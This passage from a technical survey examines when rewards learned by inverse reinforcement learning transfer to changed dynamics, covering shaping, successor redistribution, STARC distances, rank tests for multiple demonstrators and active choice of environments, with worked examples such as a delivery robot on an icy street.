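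However, shaping and scaling can't turn either reward into the other, because they never reverse the ranking of two paths that start in the same state. Suppose the agent takes a₁ once and receives no reward afterwards. The path that stays in s₁ is better than the path that moves to s₂ under R₁, but worse under R₂. This reversal doesn't affect behaviour because both paths begin with the same action and chance determines which one occurs, so the agent can't choose between them.

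This is consistent with the necessity theorem, even though R₂ − R₁ isn't potential shaping and adding it to R₁ preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. The theorem applies only to terms that preserve optimal policies for every reward, and R₂ − R₁ does so only for some, including R₁. Suppose the true reward is instead 0.25 for another action, a₂, and zero for everything else, and both actions lead to s₂, where nothing further happens. Then a₂ is the better action, but adding R₂ − R₁ gives a₁ a reward of 0.5 and makes a₁ better.

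Positive scaling preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. Doubling a reward R, for example, is the same as adding the term F = R. But adding the same F to the reward −R/2 gives R/2, which reverses every preference.

The stricter requirement suits an engineer who designs a bonus before knowing the task. A learner needs only the weaker one, since there is a single true reward. The weaker requirement allows more transformations, but changing the reward for one action can break the agreement between R₁ and R₂. If a₂ gave a guaranteed reward of 0.75 under both, and both actions always led to s₂, then a₂ would be better under R₁ and a₁ under R₂. Skalse and Abate do not characterise all the pairs that agree under every τ. They see little practical use in doing so for now, because none of the learning methods they analyse can guarantee such strong agreement from data in a single environment.

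### Shaping with and without access to the successor state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that shaped rewards may fail when the dynamics change. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves optimal policies under all dynamics. Both claims are correct because they concern different functions.

The shaped reward of Ng and colleagues is R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). When the agent lands somewhere new, the reward uses the potential of the state it actually reached. The example that Fu and colleagues give to support their warning uses a reward that can't depend on s'. For general dynamics, its shaped form is

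R̂(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE₁[Φ(S')] − Φ(s),

where E₁ is the average under the training dynamics τ₁. Like the 8 stored for the icy street, this average goes out of date when the dynamics change.

The two shaped rewards differ by γΦ(s') − γE₁[Φ(S')], which averages to zero under τ₁. The difference is therefore a successor redistribution, which does not transfer to other dynamics. Skalse and Abate observe that, for rewards of the form R(s,a), redistribution alone permits no change and shaping alone usually permits only a constant one, but the two together permit R̂ for any Φ. Either step alone generally makes the reward depend on s', and combining them removes that dependence.

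Fu and colleagues illustrate the failure with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the only action in A or B leads back to S. Leaving A gives a reward of 1 and leaving B gives −1. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S, shaping moves each reward one step earlier, to the step that enters A or B, where it becomes 0.9 or −0.9. In the new environment, a leads to B and b leads to A.

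| Learned reward | What it pays | Choice after the swap | True value from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 1 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B | b | 4.74 |
| Shaped, with access to s' | 0.9 for entering A, −0.9 for entering B | b | 4.74 |
| Shaped, stored by action | 0.9 for a, −0.9 for b | a | −4.74 |

All three rewards explain the training behaviour equally well. The last two also give the same reward for every transition that occurs in training, but they differ in the reward for action a when it leads to B, which never happened in training.

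### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it gives the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. They propose obtaining such a reward by making it depend only on the current state.

Their first theorem assumes that the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r'(s) depend only on the state and give the same soft-optimal policy in training. It also requires the training dynamics to be decomposable, which means that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Under these assumptions, r' equals r plus a constant and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics.

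The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q-functions that differ only by some function f of the state. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives, for every action a,

r'(s) − r(s) = γE₁[f(S')] − f(s).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of f over the next state must be the same for every action in s. In a deterministic environment, f is therefore equal at all the states that s can lead to. Because the links connect all the states, f is constant, and so is r' − r.

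The three-state example fails the condition because no state leads to both S and A in one step. So f can be 0 at S and 10 at both A and B, which changes the rewards for leaving S, A and B from 0, 1 and −1 to 9, −9 and −11. The agent behaves the same in training under either reward. But if it can later wait in S, waiting forever is worth 0 under the true reward and 90 under the learned one, so the agent never leaves and loses the 4.74 it could have got by visiting A. If waiting had been possible during training, S would have led to all three states, the condition would have held, and the demonstrator's choice not to wait would have ruled this reward out.

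Fu and colleagues state the theorem for random dynamics too, but their proof wrongly infers equal values of f from equal averages. A counterexample has two states, X and Y, and two actions, each of which leads to X or Y with equal probability from either state. All states are linked, but since the actions have the same effect, the soft-optimal policy chooses between them at random under any state-only reward. A learner could therefore conclude that the reward is 1 in Y and 0 in X when the truth is the reverse, and would then choose wrongly once the dynamics changed so that actions affected which state came next. The same problem can arise when the actions differ, as in the earlier gamble with rewards on leaving g and h, where the potentials also cancelled on average.

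Random dynamics require that only a constant f has the same average over next states for every action in each state. With n states and k actions, equal averages give n(k − 1) equations for n unknowns, so an environment with varied transitions will usually meet this requirement. The environments that Fu and colleagues generated at random have 16 states and 4 actions, which gives 48 equations for 16 unknowns.

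A constant left over in the reward is harmless only if episodes never end or always last equally long. Otherwise it can make the agent loop instead of ending the episode, as with the learned advantages discussed earlier.

To separate the reward from the shaping, Fu and colleagues' algorithm learns a sum of two functions,

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

and keeps g for use elsewhere. In a deterministic environment that meets the condition, with a state-only true reward, they prove that g recovers the reward and h the optimal value function, each up to a constant. For every transition that occurs in training, the whole sum then equals the optimal advantage. Storing those numbers by state and action would give a reward that always recommends the old policy. But the sum itself is potential shaping with access to s', so by the theorem of Ng and colleagues it would transfer as well as g does.

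### Must a safe reward ignore the successor state?

Fu and colleagues' second theorem is a converse, under which a reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend on the state alone. The shaped reward in the middle row of the three-state table is a counterexample. It depends on s', since the rewards for entering A and B differ. Its Q-values differ from the true ones by Φ(s) under any dynamics, which is the relation the theorem assumes. It also gives the right policy before and after the swap.

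The proof in the appendix covers less than the theorem. It is meant to show that any dependence on the action or the successor state can cause a failure, but it works through only the three-state reward stored by action. For rewards of the form r'(s,a), the claim is correct and the proof is short. If r' assigns different rewards to two actions in some state, there are dynamics in which both actions lead to the same successor state. The two actions are then equally good under the true state-only reward, but not under r'.

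For rewards that can depend on s', the argument of Jenner and colleagues suggests that if r' and r have the same soft-optimal policy under every τ, then r' − r must add up to the same total along all paths from a given state, so it must be potential shaping. A state-only reward is therefore one safe choice among many. Its advantage is practical, because a learner that can't represent γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can't store an average of it either.

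All of this assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-state example likes action a regardless of where it leads, so that the row stored by action is the true reward. The training behaviour is the same, so a state-only learner still infers that A is good and B is bad. After the swap, the learner chooses b to reach A and scores −4.74 under the true reward, whereas repeating a would have scored 4.74.

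## How wrong a transferred reward can be, and whether similar dynamics help

A learner that lets the reward depend on the successor state can represent more true rewards than a state-only learner, but it also allows successor redistribution, which made the agent lose 1.3 in the gamble and reversed the ranking of policies on the slippery grid. The dynamics changed a lot in both cases. When the new environment closely resembles the old one, whether the errors are small depends mostly on how large the rewards can be.

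### Any expected reward at all

Take any true reward R₁, training dynamics τ₁ and new dynamics τ₂. For every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between the two, choose any number L(s,a). Skalse and colleagues prove that some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by successor redistribution under τ₁ and yet satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S')] = L(s,a), with S' drawn from τ₂(s,a),

for all of those pairs at once.

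We can treat each pair separately, because no two pairs share an entry of the reward function. Write p and q for the pair's transition probabilities under τ₁ and τ₂, as vectors with one entry per successor state. Let r be the vector of rewards we are looking for, and m the average of R₁ under p. We need

p·r = m and q·r = L.

These two equations could conflict only if one vector were a multiple of the other, say q = cp. The entries of each vector sum to 1, so c would have to be 1 and the vectors would be equal. Since p and q differ, they are linearly independent, and a solution exists however close together they are.

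Suppose an action leads to two outcomes, with rewards x and y. Their probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) in training and (0.51, 0.49) in the new environment. For the action's expected reward to be 1 in training and −10 in the new environment, we need 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.51x + 0.49y = −10. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01(x − y) = −11, so x − y = −1,100. Since x + y = 2, the rewards are −549 and 551. If each probability changed by only 0.001, the same shift in expected reward would require rewards of −5,499 and 5,501.

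If the dynamics differ for every state-action pair, we can choose all the expected rewards in the new environment freely, so any policy can be optimal there under a reward that fits the training data perfectly. If they differ for only one pair, we can choose only that pair's expected reward, but a large enough value can make the agent go to that state and take that action from anywhere it can reach the state. Skalse and colleagues point out that simulators used for training often differ slightly from the real world in this way.

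### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The size of the difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. R and 100R can be far apart although they rank all policies identically, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close but rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances, which depend on the dynamics and the discount.

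The calculation begins by removing potential shaping and successor redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π and replace the reward by

E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')] − V^π(s),

which is the advantage of action a under π. Rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution have the same advantages. The policy has to stay the same for all rewards, because this step must be linear, and the optimal advantage is not. Next, we divide the result by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which removes positive scaling. The distance is half the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In between, an angle θ between the two results gives a distance of sin(θ/2).

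For the delivery robot on the icy street, if π chooses at random among the three actions at the depot, the street, the tunnel and declining are worth 6, 9 and 0. These values average 5, so the advantages are 1, 4 and −5. Without a penalty for the ditch, the values are 8, 9 and 0 and the advantages are about 2.3, 3.3 and −5.7. The two advantage vectors point in nearly the same direction, and the distance is 0.12.

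The distance is useful because it limits regret in both directions. Let d be the distance between R₁ and R₂, and suppose R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁. Skalse and Abate prove that switching from π₁ to π₂ then loses, under R₁, at most

U × d × (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy),

where R₁ determines all the values and the constant U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. They also prove that some switch of this kind loses at least a fixed positive multiple of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

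The table compares three learned rewards with the robot's true one. The "worst loss" is the largest loss from any switch between policies, including randomised ones, that counts as an improvement under the learned reward. It is given as a percentage of 9, the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Learned reward | Distance, icy street (80%) | Worst loss | Distance, gritted street (92%) | Worst loss |
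|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditch 0 | 0.12 | 22% | 0.04 | 9% |
| Ditch −50 | 0.43 | 73% | 0.19 | 36% |
| Street pays 5 at the door, 10 in the ditch | 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 33% |

In this example, the worst loss is roughly twice the distance. Gritting the street reduces the distance for the free ditch from 0.12 to 0.04, even though this change makes the robot pick the wrong route, because the wrong route is then only 0.6 worse than the right one. The last reward differs from the true one by successor redistribution, and its distance rises from zero as soon as the ice changes.

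### Every true reward has bad companions

Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about transfer for data sources that successor redistribution does not affect, which include optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal behaviour. The first shows that if τ₂ differs from τ₁ for even one state-action pair, a reward learned from the data is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under τ₂. The second shows that, for every possible set of data, the rewards that fit it have the maximum diameter of 1 under τ₂. The diameter of a set of rewards is the largest distance between two of its members, or the limit such distances approach.

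The gritted street is an example. Moving reward between the street's outcomes gives 10 − k at the door and −10 + 4k in the ditch, which averages 6 on the ice for any k. After the gritting, the street is worth 8.4 − 0.6k, which is −51.6 when k = 100 and 68.4 when k = −100. These two rewards are 0.99 apart, and the distance approaches 1 as k grows. If gritting raised the success rate only from 80% to 80.1%, k = ±12,000 would give about the same distance.

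The diameter measures the gap between two rewards that fit the data, and the gap between the learned reward and the true one can be smaller. In the robot's case, every choice of k produces a reward within 0.85 of the true reward. But if two rewards are almost 1 apart, no reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both. So whatever the true reward is, some reward that fits the data is at least about 0.5 from it in the new environment.

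The results for a changed discount are similar, with potential shaping in place of successor redistribution. A small change again does harm only when the reward is large. For example, if the discount falls from 0.9 to 0.89, a state's potential must be 100 to change the value of a detour through that state by 1.

### A slightly wrong model of the dynamics

A reward can also be wrong without transfer if the learner misjudges the demonstrator's environment. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a learner tolerates such an error. The learner has a model f of how rewards produce behaviour, but the demonstrator follows g. f is robust to misspecification with g if every reward that explains the observed behaviour under f is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that f would give an equivalent reward if it were correct, and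 that the demonstrator never behaves in a way that f rules out.

A learner that misjudges how often a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes infers a reward of the wrong scale, but that reward still ranks all policies correctly. An error about the dynamics can instead lead the learner to the wrong optimal policies. Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator who acts under τ₂ and a learner who wrongly assumes τ₁. If successor redistribution does not affect the behavioural model, the learner has no guarantee of finding the right optimal policies under any dynamics τ₃, however close τ₁ and τ₂ are.

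This follows from the transfer theorem, because τ₃ can't equal both τ₁ and τ₂. If τ₃ differs from τ₁, the learner's model allows rewards that disagree with each other under τ₃. If τ₃ equals τ₁, it differs from τ₂, so two possible true rewards can produce the same behaviour under τ₂ but disagree under τ₃. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

Suppose the robot gets through the icy street 80% of the time, but the learner believes the figure is 79%. The learner can tell from the robot's behaviour that the street is worth 6. One reward that fits is 10 at the door and about −9.05 in the ditch. With the real ice, the street is then worth 6.19, a harmless error. Another reward that fits is 110 at the door and about −385 in the ditch. With this reward, the same one-point error in the success rate makes the street worth 10.95 on the real ice, so an agent that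 trains there abandons the tunnel and loses 3.

If the agent also plans with the wrong success rate of 79% and then acts on the real street, the two errors cancel, because every reward that fits makes the street worth 6 at 79%, which is its true value at 80%. The risk returns if the success rate really falls to 79%. Moderate learned rewards do not remove this risk, because the true reward might be extreme. For example, if the true reward is −90 for reaching the door by the street and 390 for the ditch, the street is worth 6 at 80% but 10.8 at 79%. Using the learned reward, the agent still values the street at 6, so it takes the tunnel and loses 1.8.

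Skalse and Abate also prove a version with distances, in which the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, however small the misspecification. They describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. This is a large error, but it corresponds to an angle of 60°, and a right angle would give 0.71.

### A bound for similar dynamics

All the extreme cases so far needed extreme rewards, and a short derivation explains why. Suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same expected reward under τ₁ for every state and action, and let D = R₁ − R₂. Since D averages to zero under τ₁, its average under τ₂ is

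E₂[D] = E₂[D] − E₁[D] = Σ (τ₂(s'|s,a) − τ₁(s'|s,a)) D(s,a,s'), summing over s'.

Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences in transition probabilities, taken for the state and action where it is largest, and let M be the largest absolute value of D. Then

|E₂[D]| ≤ εM.

A policy's value adds up one such error per step, discounted, so the two rewards disagree about any policy's value under τ₂ by at most

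εM(1 + γ + γ² + …) = εM/(1 − γ).

In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, ε is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the true reward is 1 for both outcomes, the learned rewards of −549 and 551 each differ from it by 550, so εM = 0.02 × 550 = 11. The error in the example is also 11, so no smaller difference between the learned and true rewards could have produced it.

If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, M is at most 2. With the same ε, the error in expected reward is at most 0.04, and with γ = 0.9 the error in any policy's value is at most 0.4. The agent might overrate the policy it chooses by 0.4 and underrate the best one by 0.4, so it loses at most 0.8, where values can range from −10 to 10.

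The bound also explains how the slippery grid produced a complete reversal with small rewards. The two reward functions differ by at most 2 for any possible move, but the change from slippery to firm ground is large, with ε = 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. The bound on the error per step is therefore 4/3 × 2 ≈ 2.67, and the actual error was 2. A large error requires a large ε or a large M, and the transfer theorems hold for any ε above zero because they place no limit on M.

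For any action, the optimal Q-values under R₁ and R₂ differ by at most εM/(1 − γ) in the new environment. If the best action under the learned reward has a Q-value that exceeds every other action's by more than twice that amount, it is also the best action under the true reward. In the example above, this threshold is 0.8.

When the dynamics change a lot but only in a few places, counting how often the policy takes the affected actions gives a tighter bound than dividing by 1 − γ. For example, a new wall across a corridor can raise ε to its maximum of 2 for the actions that lead through the corridor. The error in a policy's value is then at most 2M times the expected discounted number of times the policy takes those actions. If that expected number is 0.05 and M is 2, the error is at most 0.2.

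### Where the bound stops helping

Similar dynamics offer little protection if the small difference between them includes a disaster, because M depends on the true reward as well as the learned one. Engineers can keep learned rewards between −1 and 1, but the true reward of an accident can be much lower. Suppose an accident that was impossible in training now replaces an ordinary outcome 1% of the time, and its true reward is −1,000. If the learned reward for the accident is zero, it is wrong by an average of 10 per use of the action, even though ε is only 0.02.

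Demonstrations also leave potential shaping open, and this makes the guarantee weaker. When a learned and a true reward explain the same behaviour, they can differ by shaping plus a redistribution, and the two can partly cancel, so that both rewards look small. The potential is the difference between the two rewards' value functions in training. For rewards between −1 and 1, it can therefore reach 2/(1 − γ), or 20 with γ = 0.9. Shaping itself does no harm in the new environment, but the redistribution can be about as large as the potential. Working through the same steps, the error per step is at most

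ε(2 + γ × 20) = 0.02 × 20 = 0.4,

ten times the earlier figure. The possible loss rises from 0.8 to 8, which is a lot when values range from −10 to 10.

A limit on the size of rewards also barely constrains what STARC distances measure, which is the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. In a task with rewards between −1 and 1, those policies might differ in return by only 0.01. An error of 0.04 can reverse their order, so the distance can be 1 although the agent loses only 0.01. Skalse and Abate use a related construction to show that fixing the overall size of the reward function is not enough to make inference robust to small errors in the observed policy. A reward function can reach the required size mostly through shaping and barely distinguish one policy from another.

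### Which case a real learner is in

The theorems consider every reward that fits unlimited data, but a real algorithm returns only one and is usually biased toward some rewards over others. Skalse and Abate examine whether this bias can make transfer work. Knowing the bias is not enough if the true reward could be anything. Two possible true rewards that produce the same data lead the algorithm to the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them if their optimal policies differ in the new environment. Assumptions about the true reward alone are not enough either, because every true reward produces the same data as some reward that transfers badly.

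The two together can work, and the preference for simple rewards in the slippery grid is one example. In general, suppose the true reward belongs to some set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner returns a member of that set whenever one fits. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The set could also contain all rewards below a certain size, or all those that are zero for most transitions. Much depends on the choice of set, and Skalse and Abate leave open which sets suit real tasks.

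In the icy street example, suppose a learner knows that the street is worth 6, the tunnel 9 and declining 0, and chooses the rewards for the street's two outcomes that have the smallest sum of squares. It picks 7.06 for the door and 1.76 for the ditch. After the gritting, these rewards value the street at 6.6 instead of its true 8.4, so the robot correctly stays with the tunnel. If the street becomes 99% safe, its true worth is 9.8, but the learned rewards value it at 7.0, so the robot stays in the tunnel and loses 0.8. The preference for small rewards has prevented a disaster, but it has also given the ditch a higher reward than declining.

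Another learner assumes that only the final outcome matters and that a delivery is worth the same by either route. It then infers a reward of 10 at the door from the tunnel's value and −10 in the ditch from the street's value. These are the true rewards, so they transfer correctly to any amount of ice. The learner's assumption would fail if, for instance, the customer paid extra for the faster delivery by street.

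Researchers could examine the rewards a given algorithm learns to see how much the ambiguity affects it. If an action's learned rewards vary little across successor states, a small change in its dynamics can change its learned expected reward only slightly. They could also train the algorithm several times from different starting points and compute the STARC distances between the learned rewards, first under τ₁ and then under τ₂. Distances near zero under τ₁ but large under τ₂ would show that the ambiguity affects this algorithm in practice, not just in the worst case.

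Agreement between runs would be weaker evidence, because all the runs share the same preference. The learner that favours small rewards would return 7.06 and 1.76 every time. Someone could detect its error only by observing the reward for landing in the ditch, asking people to judge that outcome, or watching a demonstrator on a street with different ice.

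## Learning from behaviour in several environments

Observing the delivery robot both before and after the street is gritted would reveal its reward x for reaching the door and its reward y for landing in the ditch. On the original ice, the robot behaves as if the street were worth 6, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 6. After the gritting, it behaves as if the street were worth 8.4, so 0.92x + 0.08y = 8.4. Together, these equations give x = 10 and y = −10, while either one alone allows infinitely many pairs of rewards.

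The street is an easy case because the observer knows that declining the job gives no reward and that no further reward follows a delivery or a crash. Usually an action's value also includes the value of the next state. The observer doesn't know that value, and it changes with the dynamics, so each new environment adds unknowns as well as equations.

### Two expressions for one reward

Suppose two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same reward R(s,a) but act under different dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, possibly with different discounts γ₁ and γ₂. The formula of Cao and colleagues expresses the reward through a demonstrator's policy and an unknown value function, so it gives two expressions for the same number:

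R(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(S')]

R(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(S')]

Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state under τ₁ and τ₂. Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(S')] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(S')] = λ log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)).

The right-hand side depends only on observed behaviour and the weight λ, which is assumed to be known. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂ in each state. At least one degree of freedom always remains, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to v₂ adds c to every reward, which changes neither policy. If it is the only one, the equations determine v₁, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

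Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates their condition in terms of shaping. Each environment has its own set of averaged shaping terms that leave behaviour there unchanged, and the two sets may share only constants.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

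[I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ]

for all k actions. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The matrix doesn't contain the policies, so an experimenter can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, a setting in which Cao and colleagues had recovered the reward without checking their condition. The rank was 35, as required, for all 100 random seeds. They also used a 100-cell grid in which a move takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This modest difference was enough to recover a reward that depended on both the cell and the direction of movement.

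The demonstrators can also differ only in their discounts. A patient demonstrator gives later rewards more weight than an impatient one, which helps an observer separate immediate rewards from future ones. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works exactly when only a constant function has the same average over next states for every action in each state. Their grid met this requirement, which also applies to learning a state-only reward from one demonstrator.

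A deadline can provide similar variation within a single environment. Suppose the demonstrator has a fixed number of steps, the final payoff is known, and the reward doesn't change over time. Only the known payoff follows the last step, so behaviour on that step determines the reward up to one number per state. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour on earlier steps determines those numbers too, up to a constant. In a deterministic environment, for example, it does so if the starting state has an action that leaves the agent there, the agent can reach every state within d steps, and the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away.

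All these results require that the demonstrators share a reward and know the dynamics they face. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert who adapts as the environment changes. Economists use differences between markets for the same purpose.

### A reward for a third environment

In the earlier three-state example, an agent in S goes to A or B and then returns. The reward assigned to actions led to the wrong choice once a and b swapped destinations. An observer who also watches a demonstrator after the swap can rule this reward out, because the demonstrator then prefers b.

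The two environments still fail the rank test. A and B offer only one action each, so there are only four distinct equations for six unknowns, and the rank is 4 instead of the required 5. The potential described earlier, with one value at S and another at both A and B, would still go undetected.

This remaining ambiguity is harmless in some new environments. Suppose a and b now lead to A or B with new probabilities. Whatever the agent does, it still alternates between S and either A or B, so the potential affects all policies equally. But if a now leaves the agent in S and b leads to A, the potential can make the agent stay in S forever, as before.

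Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this weaker goal. Let M₁₂ be the stacked matrix for the two observed environments, and let M₁₂₃ be the larger matrix that also equates the reward's expressions in environments 1 and 3. Every reward that fits the behaviour in environments 1 and 2 gives the soft-optimal policy in environment 3 exactly when

rank M₁₂ = rank M₁₂₃ − n.

A demonstrator in the third environment would therefore reveal nothing more about the reward. In the three-state example, rank M₁₂ is 4. With the new probabilities, rank M₁₂₃ is 7, and the test succeeds because 7 − 3 = 4. When action a leaves the agent in S, rank M₁₂₃ is 8 and the test fails.

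The weaker goal matters because full identification is sometimes impossible. An exogenous variable is a part of the state that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. An extra reward of 5 on rainy days therefore affects no decision, and observing behaviour in more environments with different weather cannot rule it out. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant when such a variable exists. The extra 5 can change the agent's decisions if the reward is reused where the agent can choose between a rainy place and a dry one.

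They tested this on a grid with 400 states. The state includes the wind's direction, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. The reward remained ambiguous however many demonstrators they used. After four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of winds, adding more gave no new information, and the recovered reward gave the optimal policy under a distribution that no demonstrator had faced.

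Their other example is a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity. Two environments, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, gave a rank of 552, but identification needs 799. This leaves 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined, far more than the 20 that come from adding a constant at each productivity level. Yet the test for a third environment succeeded even with shocks of size 0.6.

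Rolland and colleagues recovered more of the reward when they assumed that it was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. The same two environments then determined all three weights exactly. The usual constant was also fixed, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state.

### When the data are finite

The rank tests assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. If the environments are similar, small errors in these probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, if the robot's second street had a success rate of 80.1% instead of 92%, it would be worth 6.02, and the two equations would give x − y = 0.02/0.001 = 20, as before. If the observer estimated 6.03 instead, the difference would be 30, and the inferred reward for the ditch would be −18.

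*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds but a reward with the wrong sign fits almost perfectly. The example has two states, and the true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 for each step in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

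With β = 0.01, a discount of 0.9 and λ = 1, the demonstrator in the second environment takes that action about 49.8% of the time. If the reward in state 1 were −1 instead of 1, it would do so about 50.2% of the time. Distinguishing the two rewards with reasonable confidence would take roughly 200,000 observed choices in state 0. Suppose that in a new environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, and state 0 always leads back to state 1. Always staying gives a discounted return of 10 under the true reward. An agent that maximises the reversed reward leaves at every opportunity and gets a true return of about 5.3.

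Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore allow for error. They call a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, its soft-optimal policy does at most ε worse than the best policy for the true reward, counting the entropy bonus for both policies.

The difference between environments can be measured geometrically. The averaged shaping terms of an environment form an n-dimensional subspace of the nk-dimensional space of rewards. Imperfect demonstrations from one environment confine the reward to a band parallel to that subspace, and demonstrations from a second environment give another band. The true reward lies where the bands overlap. This overlap is small if the bands cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel, it is long and includes rewards far from the true one.

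Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always zero, because constants belong to both subspaces. The second smallest, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. Suppose each demonstrator's policy loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward compared with the best policy for that reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward is then ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

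ε = ε̂/(C sin²(θ₂/2)).

For small angles, halving θ₂ makes this bound four times as large. C can be tiny, and it depends on factors such as the discount, the size of the rewards and the weight of the entropy bonus. With the usual entropy bonus, 1/C includes the factor e^(2M/((1 − γ)λ)), where M is the largest reward allowed. With M = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is e^20, or about 485 million. The theorem explains why different environments help, but an engineer can't use it to decide how many demonstrations to collect. These constants describe the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether they can be improved.

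For a single demonstrator, they prove a similar bound that depends on the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new ones. That angle is small when the dynamics are similar, but the bound also grows with the square of the largest distance between two allowed rewards. As in the previous section, similar dynamics give a useful bound only if the rewards are limited in size.

Their experiment used a grid with two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind pushed the agent an extra step with probability 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and the number of demonstrations ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They then reused the learned reward in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions rearranged. Stronger winds made θ₂ larger, and the learned reward came closer to the true one and transferred better to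 both environments.

### Choosing which environment to watch next

Changing an environment is sometimes much easier than collecting a demonstration. A robotics lab can simply put a heavier object on the table, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose from a fixed list of dynamics for the expert's next demonstration.

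For each candidate environment, their method calculates how strongly the expert's policy would respond to each possible change in the reward. It then selects the environment that would reveal the most about the changes that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The calculation needs a rough estimate of the reward, so the method first cycles through all the environments in a warm-up phase.

After n demonstrations, the worst loss across the listed environments is at most proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The proof builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which obtained a 1/n rate for learning in one fixed environment, where earlier guarantees had given 1/√n. In an environment that isn't on the list, reward changes that none of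 the listed environments reveal may cause a further loss, which more demonstrations can't reduce.

Villin and colleagues tested the method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten environments, and they used principal angles to control how much these differed. In some lists, all pairs differed by a similar amount, while in others, some environments were close together and others isolated. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss across 1,000 environments that were not on the list, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

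| Method | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Older method for choosing environments | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, learning a reward and planning with it did worse than copying the demonstrator's behaviour. With demonstrations from ten evenly different environments, it did much better than copying, even when the learner took the environments in turn. With uneven lists of environments, taking them in turn did barely better than copying from one environment, because many demonstrations repeated what others had already shown. Actively choosing environments helped most with these uneven lists.

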